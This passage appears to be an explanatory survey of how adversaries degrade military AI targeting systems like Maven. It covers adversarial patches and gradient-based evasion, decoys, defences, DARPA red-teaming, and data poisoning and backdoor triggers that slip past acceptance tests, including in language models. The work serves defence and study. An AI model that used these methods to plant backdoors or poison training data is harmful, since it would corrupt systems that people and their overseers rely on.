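# How Military AI, Battle Management Software and Firmware Can Be Degraded by an Adversary

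## What the systems are and what it means to degrade them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles and buildings in sensor data, merge reports from many sources and suggest what a commander might do next. Most of this AI is part of battle management software, which combines reports from sensors and units into one picture and helps commanders plan, assign and track actions. When such software ranks, summarises or recommends but leaves the decision to a person, it is called a decision-support system. The best documented example is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 programme for finding objects in drone video. The US Army is building a separate platform called NGC2. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) lists Russia, China and Israel among the other countries adopting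 AI decision-support systems.

An adversary can degrade such a system without destroying it. The AI depends on ordinary software, which depends on firmware and chips from many suppliers, and a fault at any of these levels can affect what the commander sees on screen.

### From a drone picture to a recommendation

For example, a drone might circle over a road where a missile launcher stands. Its sensor is a camera, which turns light into a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. The drone radios a new grid to the ground many times a second.

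A program called a recognition model then takes the grid and returns a list of objects, each with a position, a label such as "launcher" and a score for how well the picture fits the label. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Maven's users see a yellow box around the object in the live video, and an analyst then confirms or rejects the identification.

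A single detection from one camera is weak evidence, so data fusion combines it with whatever else is known about the location, such as a radar track, an intercepted radio signal and a years-old map marking the neighbouring compound. The fusion software has to determine whether two reports describe the same launcher and how much weight to give an old report. Katrina Manson, a journalist whose book on Maven is a source for CSIS, reported that the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, took in 179 data sources in 2024. Project Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, said that before such tools, analysts spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

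The battle management software then shows the launcher on a map alongside friendly forces and civilian populations. When a user selects the launcher, the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it and lists the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same sensors. Newer versions of Maven also contain a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to interpret and produce it. The model summarises documents, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and proposes courses of action.

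All of these programs need an operating system, which starts them, shares out memory and processor time, and controls which program may read which file. Firmware sits below the operating system. It is the low-level software stored in a device that starts the device and runs its chips, whose circuits do the arithmetic. The camera, the drone, the radio relay, the server and the staff officer's laptop each have their own firmware and chips, and the picture of the launcher passes through all of them. A recognition model cannot check that the processor multiplied correctly, nor can the map software check that the camera pointed where its firmware reported.

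### Weights, training and use

A recognition model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights, of which a large model has millions or billions. The program multiplies an image's pixel values by weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple fixed function. It repeats these steps on the results for many rounds, until it produces a score for each possible label. The difference between a launcher and a lorry is encoded in the weights, not in any line of the program, so an engineer cannot find a planted fault by reading through the weights.

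Training sets the model's weights. Developers run labelled pictures through the model and measure how far its scores fall from the right answers, a quantity called the loss. For each weight, the training program works out how a small increase would change the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it: new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss. After many repetitions, the developers stop and fix the weights. They may then shrink the model to fit the small computer on a drone, for instance by rounding each weight from 32 bits to 8. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) counts this step as an opening for attack in itself. In use, the model labels new pictures, and its weights stay the same until someone retrains it. An attacker who corrupts the training data (poisoning) therefore changes the weights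 and all later results. Altering the scene during use (evasion) causes errors only while the alteration is in view.

### Degradation, denial, deception and destruction

Degradation means making a system less accurate, slower or less trusted while it still appears to run. Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, write that intruders used to want access and files, but against an AI system they may prefer to add delays, flood the output with false alarms or lower the model's accuracy. Any of these can reduce users' trust.

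The drone example shows how degradation differs from denial, destruction and deception. Jamming the radio link so that the screen goes blank is denial. Shooting down the drone or permanently wiping the server is destruction. Placing a wooden launcher in a field is deception, since it works on people's beliefs and would fool an analyst who had no AI. Painting a real launcher so that the model labels it a lorry, although any person would see a launcher, is degradation, because the system becomes less accurate and nothing on the screen shows it. Degradation and deception can overlap, because the same decoy may fool the colonel and be mislabelled by the model. US military usage is slightly different. It treats denial as the general term and defines degrading a target as cutting it to a stated percentage of its capacity. It also has a separate term, manipulation, for falsifying information while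 the network seems to work normally. Attacks on AI often degrade a system and manipulate its information at the same time.

A quiet loss of accuracy can do more harm than an outage because nobody starts looking for the cause. When a screen goes blank, the staff switch to a backup, which ends the damage. When accuracy drops unnoticed, people keep acting on the results until somebody finds the problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recognition model produces 1,000 boxes a day, 50 of them wrong, and tampering raises the number of wrong ones to 150 without changing the total. Over two weeks the staff receive 1,400 extra wrong boxes, and if reviewers catch nine in ten, 140 still get through. A full day's outage would have lost 950 correct boxes, but everyone would have known which day was affected. Once the staff discover the loss of accuracy, they must also work out which earlier results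 they can still trust.

Human review is the usual answer to this, but it may be a weak safeguard. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine, a habit known as automation bias. Language models may worsen this bias. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, argue that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates invite too much deference. An attacker can exploit that deference, and can also exploit the opposite failure they warn of, in which operators bypass a system they no longer trust.

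Wrong data can pass through a working system even when no adversary is involved. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that US intelligence maps did not show that the site, once part of a military base, had long ago become a school. Officials blamed human error rather than new technology, and it remains unclear whether AI played any part. The case is still relevant to deliberate degradation because a map entry falsified by an enemy would have looked the same as an outdated one.

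A quiet attack is not always better than an obvious one. Ten minutes of blank screens during a missile raid may matter more than a month of slightly worse labels. Small errors may also average out when a system draws on well over a hundred sources. And the attacker will often be unable to tell whether a quiet attack is working, because they cannot see the other side's screens.

### What an attacker can reach

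An attacker's options depend largely on their access to the system. The easiest attacks take place in front of the sensor. They use paint, netting, decoys or heat sources and require no computer or spy, but they affect only what the sensor is pointed at at the time.

The data supply is everything a system takes in from elsewhere, including training images and their labels, maps, purchased datasets, and documents for a language model to summarise. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations cannot afford to collect and label enough data themselves, so they use public or commercial collections, which an attacker can tamper with long before they reach a classified network.

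An adversary can similarly reach a system through its software supply chain. In late 2022, attackers published a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models. Some developers' machines installed it in place of the real component, and it collected user names and files. The package stole information, but attackers with the same access could have altered the software instead.

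An attacker has a place on the network when they control a machine inside the system, through an intrusion or an insider. They can then distort the step that scales the pixel values before they reach the model, without changing the model itself. Smith and Ingram consider ordinary intrusion, "assuming cyber access", often more practical than the mathematically optimised pictures on which academic research has concentrated. For a system on classified networks, like Maven, gaining that access is most of the difficulty.

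Last, an attacker may tamper with a chip's design or manufacture. Few organisations can do this, and they must act long before the chip goes into service, but the victim cannot repair the circuit with a software update.

| Kind of access | Layers the attacker can alter | Layers that then go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scene in front of the sensor | None; only what the sensor records | Recognition model, data fusion, battle management software |
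| Data supply | Recognition model (through training), data fusion (through maps and reference data) | Battle management software, including any language model in it |
| Software supply | Recognition model, data fusion, battle management software, operating system, firmware (the sensor's included) | Any layer that relies on the altered one |
| Place on the network | Data fusion, battle management software, operating system; with enough privileges, also the recognition model and firmware | Any layer that relies on the altered one |
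| Chip design or manufacture | Chip | Potentially every layer above it on the same device |

Attacks that can affect more of a system tend to be harder to fit to a specific military need. Someone who tampers with a chip can in principle affect everything that runs on it, but must guess years ahead what software that will be and who will be using it. A soldier who paints a launcher to hide it affects very little of the system, but knows exactly which launcher needs hiding that night.

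### How far the dependence has gone

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, made Maven widely known, mostly through two figures: about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Both figures began as counts of military activity and were linked to AI only later.

The first figure appeared in Defense One's *First 24 hours of Trump's war on Iran, by the numbers* (2026), which drew on fact sheets and statements from US military units. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, repeated it on 2 March at a briefing covered in Lopez's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Caine called the attack the culmination of months, in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets, and did not credit software. CSIS later wrote that the United States used Maven "to help strike"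 the 1,000 targets, ten times as many as had been possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry go further, writing that Central Command used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly that many. Caine's account fits CSIS's weaker wording better, since planners had worked on much of the list well before the war.

The second figure, "13,000+" targets struck, comes from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, the 38th day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, tied the number to Maven in a May speech reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Retellings often report this as the number of strikes, although one target can take several. The average is about 340 targets a day, in line with the 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) cites for the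 campaign after its third week. Caine's summary, in Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026), included 4,000 "dynamic" targets, which US forces engaged in real time. If Maven's speed was decisive anywhere, it was probably against these dynamic targets, which made up less than a third of the total.

How many of the 13,000 depended on Maven is unknown. The Pentagon gave Breaking Defense no specific examples, and neither the Pentagon nor Palantir would discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor. A source familiar with Claude's military use told CBS News that the model mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports and that people still directed the targeting. The Pentagon also credited a rival model, Grok, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes*.

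The growth in users is firmer evidence of dependence than the target counts. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). It has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). CSIS notes that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people with Maven matched the performance of one that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Exercises are easier than war, but the comparison shows what a fallback would require. A force that has given up the 2,000 people and the old systems cannot restore them quickly.

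Computing power is also already short. In DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*, Stanley said his biggest fear was "really not the adversary" but whether capacity could keep up with demand. A system with so little spare capacity is easier to slow down, and an attack that wasted its computing time might be mistaken for ordinary congestion.

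Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do. One of them, Steven Feldstein, complained that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Judging success by speed and scale would also help an attacker, because the number of targets struck each day does not fall when more of the targets are wrong.

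## Deceiving sensors and recognition models in the field

An adversary who can alter only the scene in front of a sensor can display a pattern computed to exploit how the recognition model processes its input. The adversary can also use decoys, netting and false radio signals, which armies used long before recognition models existed. Most of the research is about computed patterns, but most of the evidence from military exercises is about decoys.

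### How a small change causes a large error

Evasion resembles training in reverse: the attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for the change d that solves this problem:

maximise L(x + d, y), subject to |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i

Here L is the loss and e is the largest change the attacker allows in any one pixel. If e is small, the altered picture looks the same to a person.

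An invented example with a very simple model shows how small changes add up. The model multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values, which run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "launcher". To lower the total, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.02. Each pixel then pulls the total down by 0.02 times the size of its weight. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, the total falls by

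10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

On a scale of 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.02 is about five levels, which few people would notice. But a computed pattern of that strength lowers the model's score from 1 to −1, which a standard formula converts into a drop in the probability of a launcher from 73 percent to 27 percent. Random noise of the same strength would typically shift the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much, because some pixels raise the total while others lower it. A model can therefore work well with a noisy camera and still fail against a computed pattern.

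Real recognition models are more complicated than a single sum, but they behave roughly like one for very small changes. The attacker works out whether brightening each pixel raises or lowers the loss, then shifts every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced this technique, the fast gradient sign method, in 2014.

### What the attacker has to know

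The calculation requires the model's weights, which an enemy will rarely have. The enemy can instead train a substitute model, compute the change against that, and hope the real model makes the same mistake. When this works, the attack is said to transfer.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from about 2022 by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, examined whether the attacks in academic papers would work in war. The researchers measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker lacks knowledge of the model. They trained a small model to sort tiny pictures of ten everyday things, such as cars and dogs, with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker with a perfect copy of the model cut its accuracy to 8 percent. An attacker who had neither the training data nor the right design, and had to build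 a substitute from scratch, still cut it to 18 percent.

So secrecy helped the defender by only ten percentage points. But the setting favoured the attacker, because the pictures were so alike that the substitute may have ended up very similar to the original, and because the attacker could edit every pixel directly. To edit pixels in a military system, an attacker must first break into its network, and an intruder who can do that has more destructive options. RAND therefore assumed for the rest of the study that the enemy would have to change physical objects or signals.

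The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, reached a similar view. It describes attacks that need unimpeded access to a model as unlikely to be practical against deployed systems with ordinary security, but notes that attacks developed on one model could transfer to another, which would avoid the need for such access.

### From pixels to paint

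Outdoors, the attacker can change only the object. Light, air and the camera all alter the pattern on it before the image reaches the model. At long range, the whole pattern may shrink to a few pixels whose colours blend. A circling drone films it from angles the attacker did not choose. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and sun and shade change the printed colours. Radar may not detect the ink.

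Attackers usually respond by replacing the faint change across the whole picture with a patch, a small area that can take any colours. They optimise the patch over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions. A person can easily see it, but it is more likely than the faint change to still work when captured by a camera.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on a Jeep, filming it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) as they drove it through scrub and high desert. They tested three detection models and designed patches with full knowledge of each. When they inserted the patches into pictures digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed patches had much less effect. At around 100 feet, they disrupted where the models drew the box, so that one Jeep could appear as two objects. Above that height, the camera could no longer make out the pattern and the effect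 disappeared. None of the models had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the vehicle a building even without a patch.

RAND concluded that patches against distant surveillance aircraft would have to be at least as large as football fields, too large for anything that moves. It also calculated that at 30 frames a second, a patch that works 99 percent of the time would still allow one correct detection every 3.3 seconds, enough for software to follow the vehicle. That calculation assumes errors in different frames are independent. But neighbouring frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so the correct detections would probably come in bunches, with long gaps between them.

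The football field estimate is also open to question. A patch's effect depends on how many pixels it fills, and a longer lens that shows the vehicle in more detail also shows the patch in more detail. A newer study, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026), found effects from higher up than RAND did. It used footage of three cars carrying printed patches, shot from a building about 40 metres high and from a drone at about 60 metres. From the building, a roof patch cut the detector's average confidence that it was looking at an object to between 20 and 34 percent of its level without the patch. From the drone, the figure was 21 percent in shade but 51 to 75 percent in full sun.

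Such a drop hides the car only if confidence falls below the threshold at which the software discards a detection. If normal confidence is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a fall to a quarter removes the car from the screen, while a fall to three quarters leaves it there.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a random coloured pattern on a car's roof caused most of the drop in detection score that an optimised patch did. On a standard scale from 0 to 100, which rewards both finding an object and naming it, the detector scored 56 without a patch, 20 with the random pattern and 6 with the optimised patch in the same place. Covering the roof with something unfamiliar therefore accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost, and optimisation added 14. Optimisation made more difference to the detector's confidence, which fell by 73 percent with the optimised patch and 29 percent with the random one. The attacker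 also had full access to the detector, a design from 2018. Patches laid around the car lowered confidence most in simulation but did worse than roof patches once printed, so simulation was a poor guide even to which attack to choose.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites earlier tests with printed patches, in which researchers found overhead attacks substantially harder than attacks in the settings studied before and suspected that others had overstated the threat. Some experiments described as physical also use scale models. The "real-world" tests in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used model cars at 1:24 scale.

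### Decoys and false signals

An army can build a decoy gun without knowing how the enemy's recognition model works. The decoy has to look like a gun to the enemy's sensors, and its makers can check that with their own cameras and radars. Camouflage netting and false radio traffic have the same advantage.

Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes an exercise at Zhurihe, a Chinese army training ground in the Gobi Desert. A Blue force opened fire at night on what it took to be the Red force's artillery. It seemed to have destroyed the batteries, and it began to move its guns before Red could shoot back. Exercise control then called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half of its fire units. The Red commander explained that he had scattered the range with decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which reproduced the signatures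 of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting had selected the decoys as targets, and firing at them had revealed the positions of Blue's guns.

Defense One gives no date for the exercise and does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the soldiers using it. Blue's commanders evidently believed the targets were real too, and might have fired without any AI. Umpires also decided the losses, and the Chinese military had reason to present the exercise favorably.

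Still, the trick is plausible, because American units have done much the same. The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes how a brigade of the 10th Mountain Division used inflatable guns and radio emitters to lure its opponents into attacking and exposing their positions. At another exercise, in August 2024, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division fitted cheap drones with an off-the-shelf circuit board and sensor to imitate their command posts electronically. These decoys drew enemy fire off target, according to Defense News' *How in house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024).

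Faster targeting makes such decoys more valuable. Dolan (2025) observes in *Like Moths to a False Flame* that detection in Ukraine often leads to immediate attack. A side that fires within a minute of a detection has little time to question why a battery is in the open. AI that shortens this interval further, as Maven does, makes decoys more likely to work unless the software is also better at spotting fakes.

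### Does ordinary deception matter more?

RAND's other experiments strengthen the case for simple methods. One simulated corner reflectors, cheap pieces of shaped metal that return a strong radar echo, on vehicles in radar images. A reflector one foot wide can produce an echo large enough to obscure nearby objects. Placing reflectors on the vehicles lowered the detection score from 57 to 32, while placing them at random in the scene did not change it. RAND still considered reflectors a poor way to hide because a bright spot attracts attention and may prompt a check with a second sensor.

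The RAND team also tested software that identifies people by voice, as an intelligence agency might use on intercepted calls. The software named the right speaker 82 percent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 70 percent with a computed disturbance that listeners could not hear, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent with a slight loss of recording quality. The comparison puts the computed attack at a disadvantage, because its inventors designed it for use against transcription software. But that attack also failed when the team played it into a microphone and sent it by radio, and an enemy can add static to a call without any research.

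RAND concluded that computed attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, because cheaper methods often work better. RAND left decoys for future work, so its study does not show how well they fool a model.

A garish patch that no person would overlook can still hide a vehicle if nobody looks at the image. In RAND's own scenario, sensors produce far more material than people can watch, and analysts check only what the model has flagged, so they never see a vehicle that the model misses. A decoy is harder to pass off, since the model will flag it and somebody may then examine it closely.

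Computed patterns can also be combined with ordinary camouflage. *VFACamou* (2026) presents a method for designing clothing meant to deceive both detection models and human observers as a drone changes height and angle, and reports lower detection rates on several detectors. An army that already prints camouflage would pay little extra for a better pattern. The cost of designing one has also fallen, if patterns developed on substitute models transfer as well outdoors as they did in RAND's small digital test. Nobody has shown such transfer to a classified military model.

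Current evidence suggests that ordinary deception is a larger problem than computed patterns. The evidence for ordinary deception comes from exercises with real units, while the best results for computed patterns come from attackers who had full access to an old detector. This gap will probably last, because a decoy crew can see whether its fake gun looks right, but a crew using a computed patch must guess how a model it has never seen will score it.

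### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training process. At each step the developers first search for the most harmful small change to a training picture, then adjust the weights so that the model gets the altered picture right:

choose the weights w that minimise the average of [ the largest L(x + d, y; w) with |dᵢ| ≤ e ]

If the search takes ten rounds of calculation per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as long. The model also often becomes less accurate on ordinary pictures, and the National Academies found that researchers do not understand this trade-off well even on standard test data. The Academies also warned that defences trained against known attacks are not effective against new ones.

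Retraining can work very well against an attack that the defender has seen. When Zhang and colleagues retrained their radar model on images with reflectors, its score recovered from 32 to 56, almost the original level. They argue that an enemy can use a given trick only once if the other side notices it, but a trick that hides vehicles is hard to notice. Retraining on battlefield images also gives the enemy a chance to influence what the model learns, which is a form of poisoning.

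Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but random smoothing does. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and takes the label that the model gives most often. If the noise has strength σ and the winning label appears with probability p, where p is above one half, then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, so that 84 percent becomes about 1. The size of a change here is its total length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

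With σ = 0.25 and p = 84 percent, the guarantee covers changes up to a length of 0.25. The invisible change in the earlier example altered 10,000 pixels by 0.02 each, so its length is 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, eight times the limit. A patch that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 has a length of 10. Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also hide the small, distant vehicles the model is meant to find. Estimating p also requires running the model many times per frame. With a thousand copies of each frame, ordinary drone video would require 30,000 runs a second. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it covers few of the changes an enemy could make with printed patches. It doesn't protect against decoys, because a good decoy is a different object that really does look like a gun.

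RAND tested some less demanding defences. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way before they reached the model made the attacks less effective but lowered accuracy by 20 percent. Keeping spare models in case the enemy stole the one in use meant dividing the training data among them, which made each model weaker. Under attack from an enemy without inside knowledge, these models scored 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. The team thought analysing each picture at several scales was more promising, since a patch that works at one size rarely works at all of them.

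Cross-checking sensors is probably the most useful defence against patches, because ink that confuses a camera leaves a radar echo unchanged. It requires more equipment and a difficult choice about what to do when sensors disagree. If one detection out of three is enough to report a target, hiding becomes hard, but a decoy needs to fool only one sensor. Requiring all three to agree makes decoys less effective but lets a vehicle stay hidden by escaping any one sensor. A majority vote is a compromise that fails when the sensors make related mistakes, which decoy makers can try to cause. Defense One lists Chinese companies selling inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts, and camouflage that covers radar, infrared and visible light together.

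Poor sensor fusion can also waste good sensors. Zhang and colleagues examined the 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber test car with cameras, radar and laser sensors killed a pedestrian. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified her at least six times and discarded her previous movements each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes. Such software would also help against a patch that makes labels change repeatedly.

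### GARD and SABER

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has run two programmes on these problems. The first, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), develops ways to evaluate attacks on vision models and autonomous systems, according to *White paper* (2026), a study of how civilian research can move into defence. Its successor, SABER, is meant to test whole systems outdoors.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, explained the need for the new programme of that name, which he manages. He wrote that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, and that most academic work ignored physical constraints and the rest of the system around the model. SABER therefore forms a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and lets it combine physical objects, computed patterns, computer intrusion and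 electronic warfare. The attack has to make the AI itself perform worse, so jamming that only cuts a link does not count.

The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

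where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the θs are weights that add up to one. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometres an hour manages only 10 under attack, P is 0.5. Lower values of P, T and C all raise the score, and the target is a 40 percent improvement over the first experiment by the fourth. (For the drone, Bastian's slides put the mission failure rate in the numerator of P, which would make the score fall as attacks improved. Presumably they should have the success rate under attack.) Because time and cost count, a plywood decoy could outscore a patch that took months to compute, so SABER could provide the direct comparison that RAND did not make.

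DARPA's *SABER* page describes ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years, so calling SABER a test of fielded weapons is a slight overstatement. The programme manager told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model" and had given too little attention to the sensors, data links and software that feed it.

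As of early December 2026, DARPA does not appear to have published any results from SABER, and the public news concerns contracts. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reported in February that BAE Systems had received $3.9 million. Kitware (2026), an American software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract, running into 2028, to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Some findings may never become public because Bastian's plan keeps part of the red team's work classified.

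## Poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in models

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can determine in advance how the model will respond, whereas a soldier who paints a launcher has to guess. Such poisoning can make the model commit more mistakes of every kind, or it can plant a backdoor, which causes errors when a chosen trigger appears and leaves the model accurate otherwise.

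### Why a backdoor passes an acceptance test

Suppose an army orders a classifier to tell launchers from lorries in overhead pictures. The developers train it on 10,000 pictures, half of each kind. Before accepting it, the army tests it on 2,000 new pictures and requires it to classify 95 percent of them correctly.

An attacker who randomly swaps the labels on thousands of training pictures might lower the model's score to 85 percent. The army would then reject the model, losing time and money but never using it in the field. A more careful attacker takes 100 of the launcher pictures, adds a small orange square to each roof and changes the label to "lorry". The trained model then classifies a launcher as a lorry whenever the square is present. None of the army's 2,000 test pictures contains an orange square, so the model scores 95 percent and goes into service.

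More tests of the same kind would not help, because the testers would have to guess the trigger. Testing on pictures held out from the poisoned collection is worse, because some of them carry both the square and the false label, so the model's wrong answer counts as correct.

### How training links the trigger to the wrong answer

Each poisoned picture produces a large loss at first, because it looks like a launcher but is labelled a lorry. Training could reduce that loss by weakening the weights that respond to a launcher's shape, but that would increase the loss on the other 4,900 launcher pictures. Only the orange square distinguishes the 100 poisoned pictures, so the weights that respond to it shift a little towards "lorry" with each round.

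Say that a launcher's shape adds 3 to the model's score, and that a positive total means "launcher". Training might settle at a point where the square subtracts 6:

launcher without the square: 3 + 0 = 3, or a 95 percent probability of "launcher"

launcher with the square: 3 − 6 = −3, or a 5 percent probability

When the square is absent, its weights contribute nothing, so ordinary accuracy stays high.

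If this account is right, clean pictures help the attacker because they leave the trigger as the only explanation for the wrong labels. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a small classifier of handwritten digits in *Homeopathic Learning*. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all as 7, and trained the classifier on these and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier mistook only 9.8 percent of them for sevens. Adding 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data raised the figure to 60.5 percent.

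An attacker who uses false labels risks discovery, because any reviewer who opens the picture will see a launcher marked as a lorry. A clean-label attack avoids this by keeping the labels correct. The attacker makes faint changes to lorry pictures so that they resemble a launcher in the model's internal calculations but not to the eye. In training, the model then learns to classify some launchers as lorries. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes early work of this kind in which no single training picture looked suspicious. It also describes attacks that change only the labels, in which the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a red car, and the attacker mislabels a small share of the pictures that contain one.

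Estimates of how much training data an attacker must poison vary widely. Reese and colleagues cite successful attacks with 1 percent of the data, and in some settings with 0.005 percent. Poisoning worked much less well on military vehicles in *AutoDetect* (2025), a study by Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues from the Dutch research organisation TNO. They collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a patch to some of the training pictures, and relabelled the vehicles in them as trucks. With 20 percent of the pictures poisoned, the patch worked at most 10 percent of the time. With 40 percent poisoned, it worked 37 to 50 percent of the time on the newer of two detectors. But that detector's score on clean pictures fell from 95 to between 65 and 77 out of 100, which any acceptance test would catch. It also labelled many unpatched vehicles as trucks, so the poisoning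 had mostly made the detector less accurate overall instead of creating a backdoor.

However, the whole collection held only 1,456 pictures. Forty percent of that is about 580, and the training set was smaller because the researchers held some pictures back for testing. If the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share, a few hundred might also be enough in a collection of a million, where they would lower the overall score far less. Liezenga and colleagues could not check this, and they argue that nobody can judge the risk properly without large, representative military datasets.

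### Points of entry in a military pipeline

Public imagery is the most exposed source. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the files separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) pointed out that anyone who buys an expired address can change what later users receive. It also showed that the Wikipedia snapshots used for training are taken on a predictable schedule, so a false edit can get into one even if volunteers soon reverse it.

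Contractors who label images have a simpler way to plant a trigger. They cannot alter the images, but Smith and Ingram cite research in which false labels alone were enough. A dishonest labeller can also claim the false labels were mistakes, since honest labellers make them too.

Developers usually download a base model that another organisation has trained on general material, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of their own. A hostile supplier can build a backdoor into the base model without access to the customer's data. Reese and colleagues describe a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier that survived fine-tuning. In later work, researchers planted one in an image encoder, the part of a model that turns pixels into general features, and it carried over into several different tasks.

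Fine-tuning data is smaller and easier to guard, so the main danger there is an insider. Reese and colleagues mention an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged a model's training by altering code.

An enemy can also stage the scenes that drones record. Liezenga and colleagues suggest fixing patches to vehicles or buildings that the defender is likely to film. However, the defender then chooses the labels. If the enemy parks marked lorries in the open, the defender will correctly label them as lorries, which the model can already recognise by their shape. The loss is therefore low from the start, and training is unlikely to attach much weight to the mark. Staging is more promising when an older model labels the new pictures and nobody checks them.

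Models that steer vehicles often learn by trial and error in a simulator, which gives an adversary another way to plant a backdoor. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simulator's developer can do this by changing how the simulated world behaves, without seeing or altering the training rewards. In the paper's tests, such a backdoor carried over to a real robot.

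### The 250-document study

Until 2025, most researchers measured poisoning as a share of the training data. This made large models look safer, because a fixed percentage of a larger dataset is more material to plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption that the amount of poison needed grows with the dataset. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

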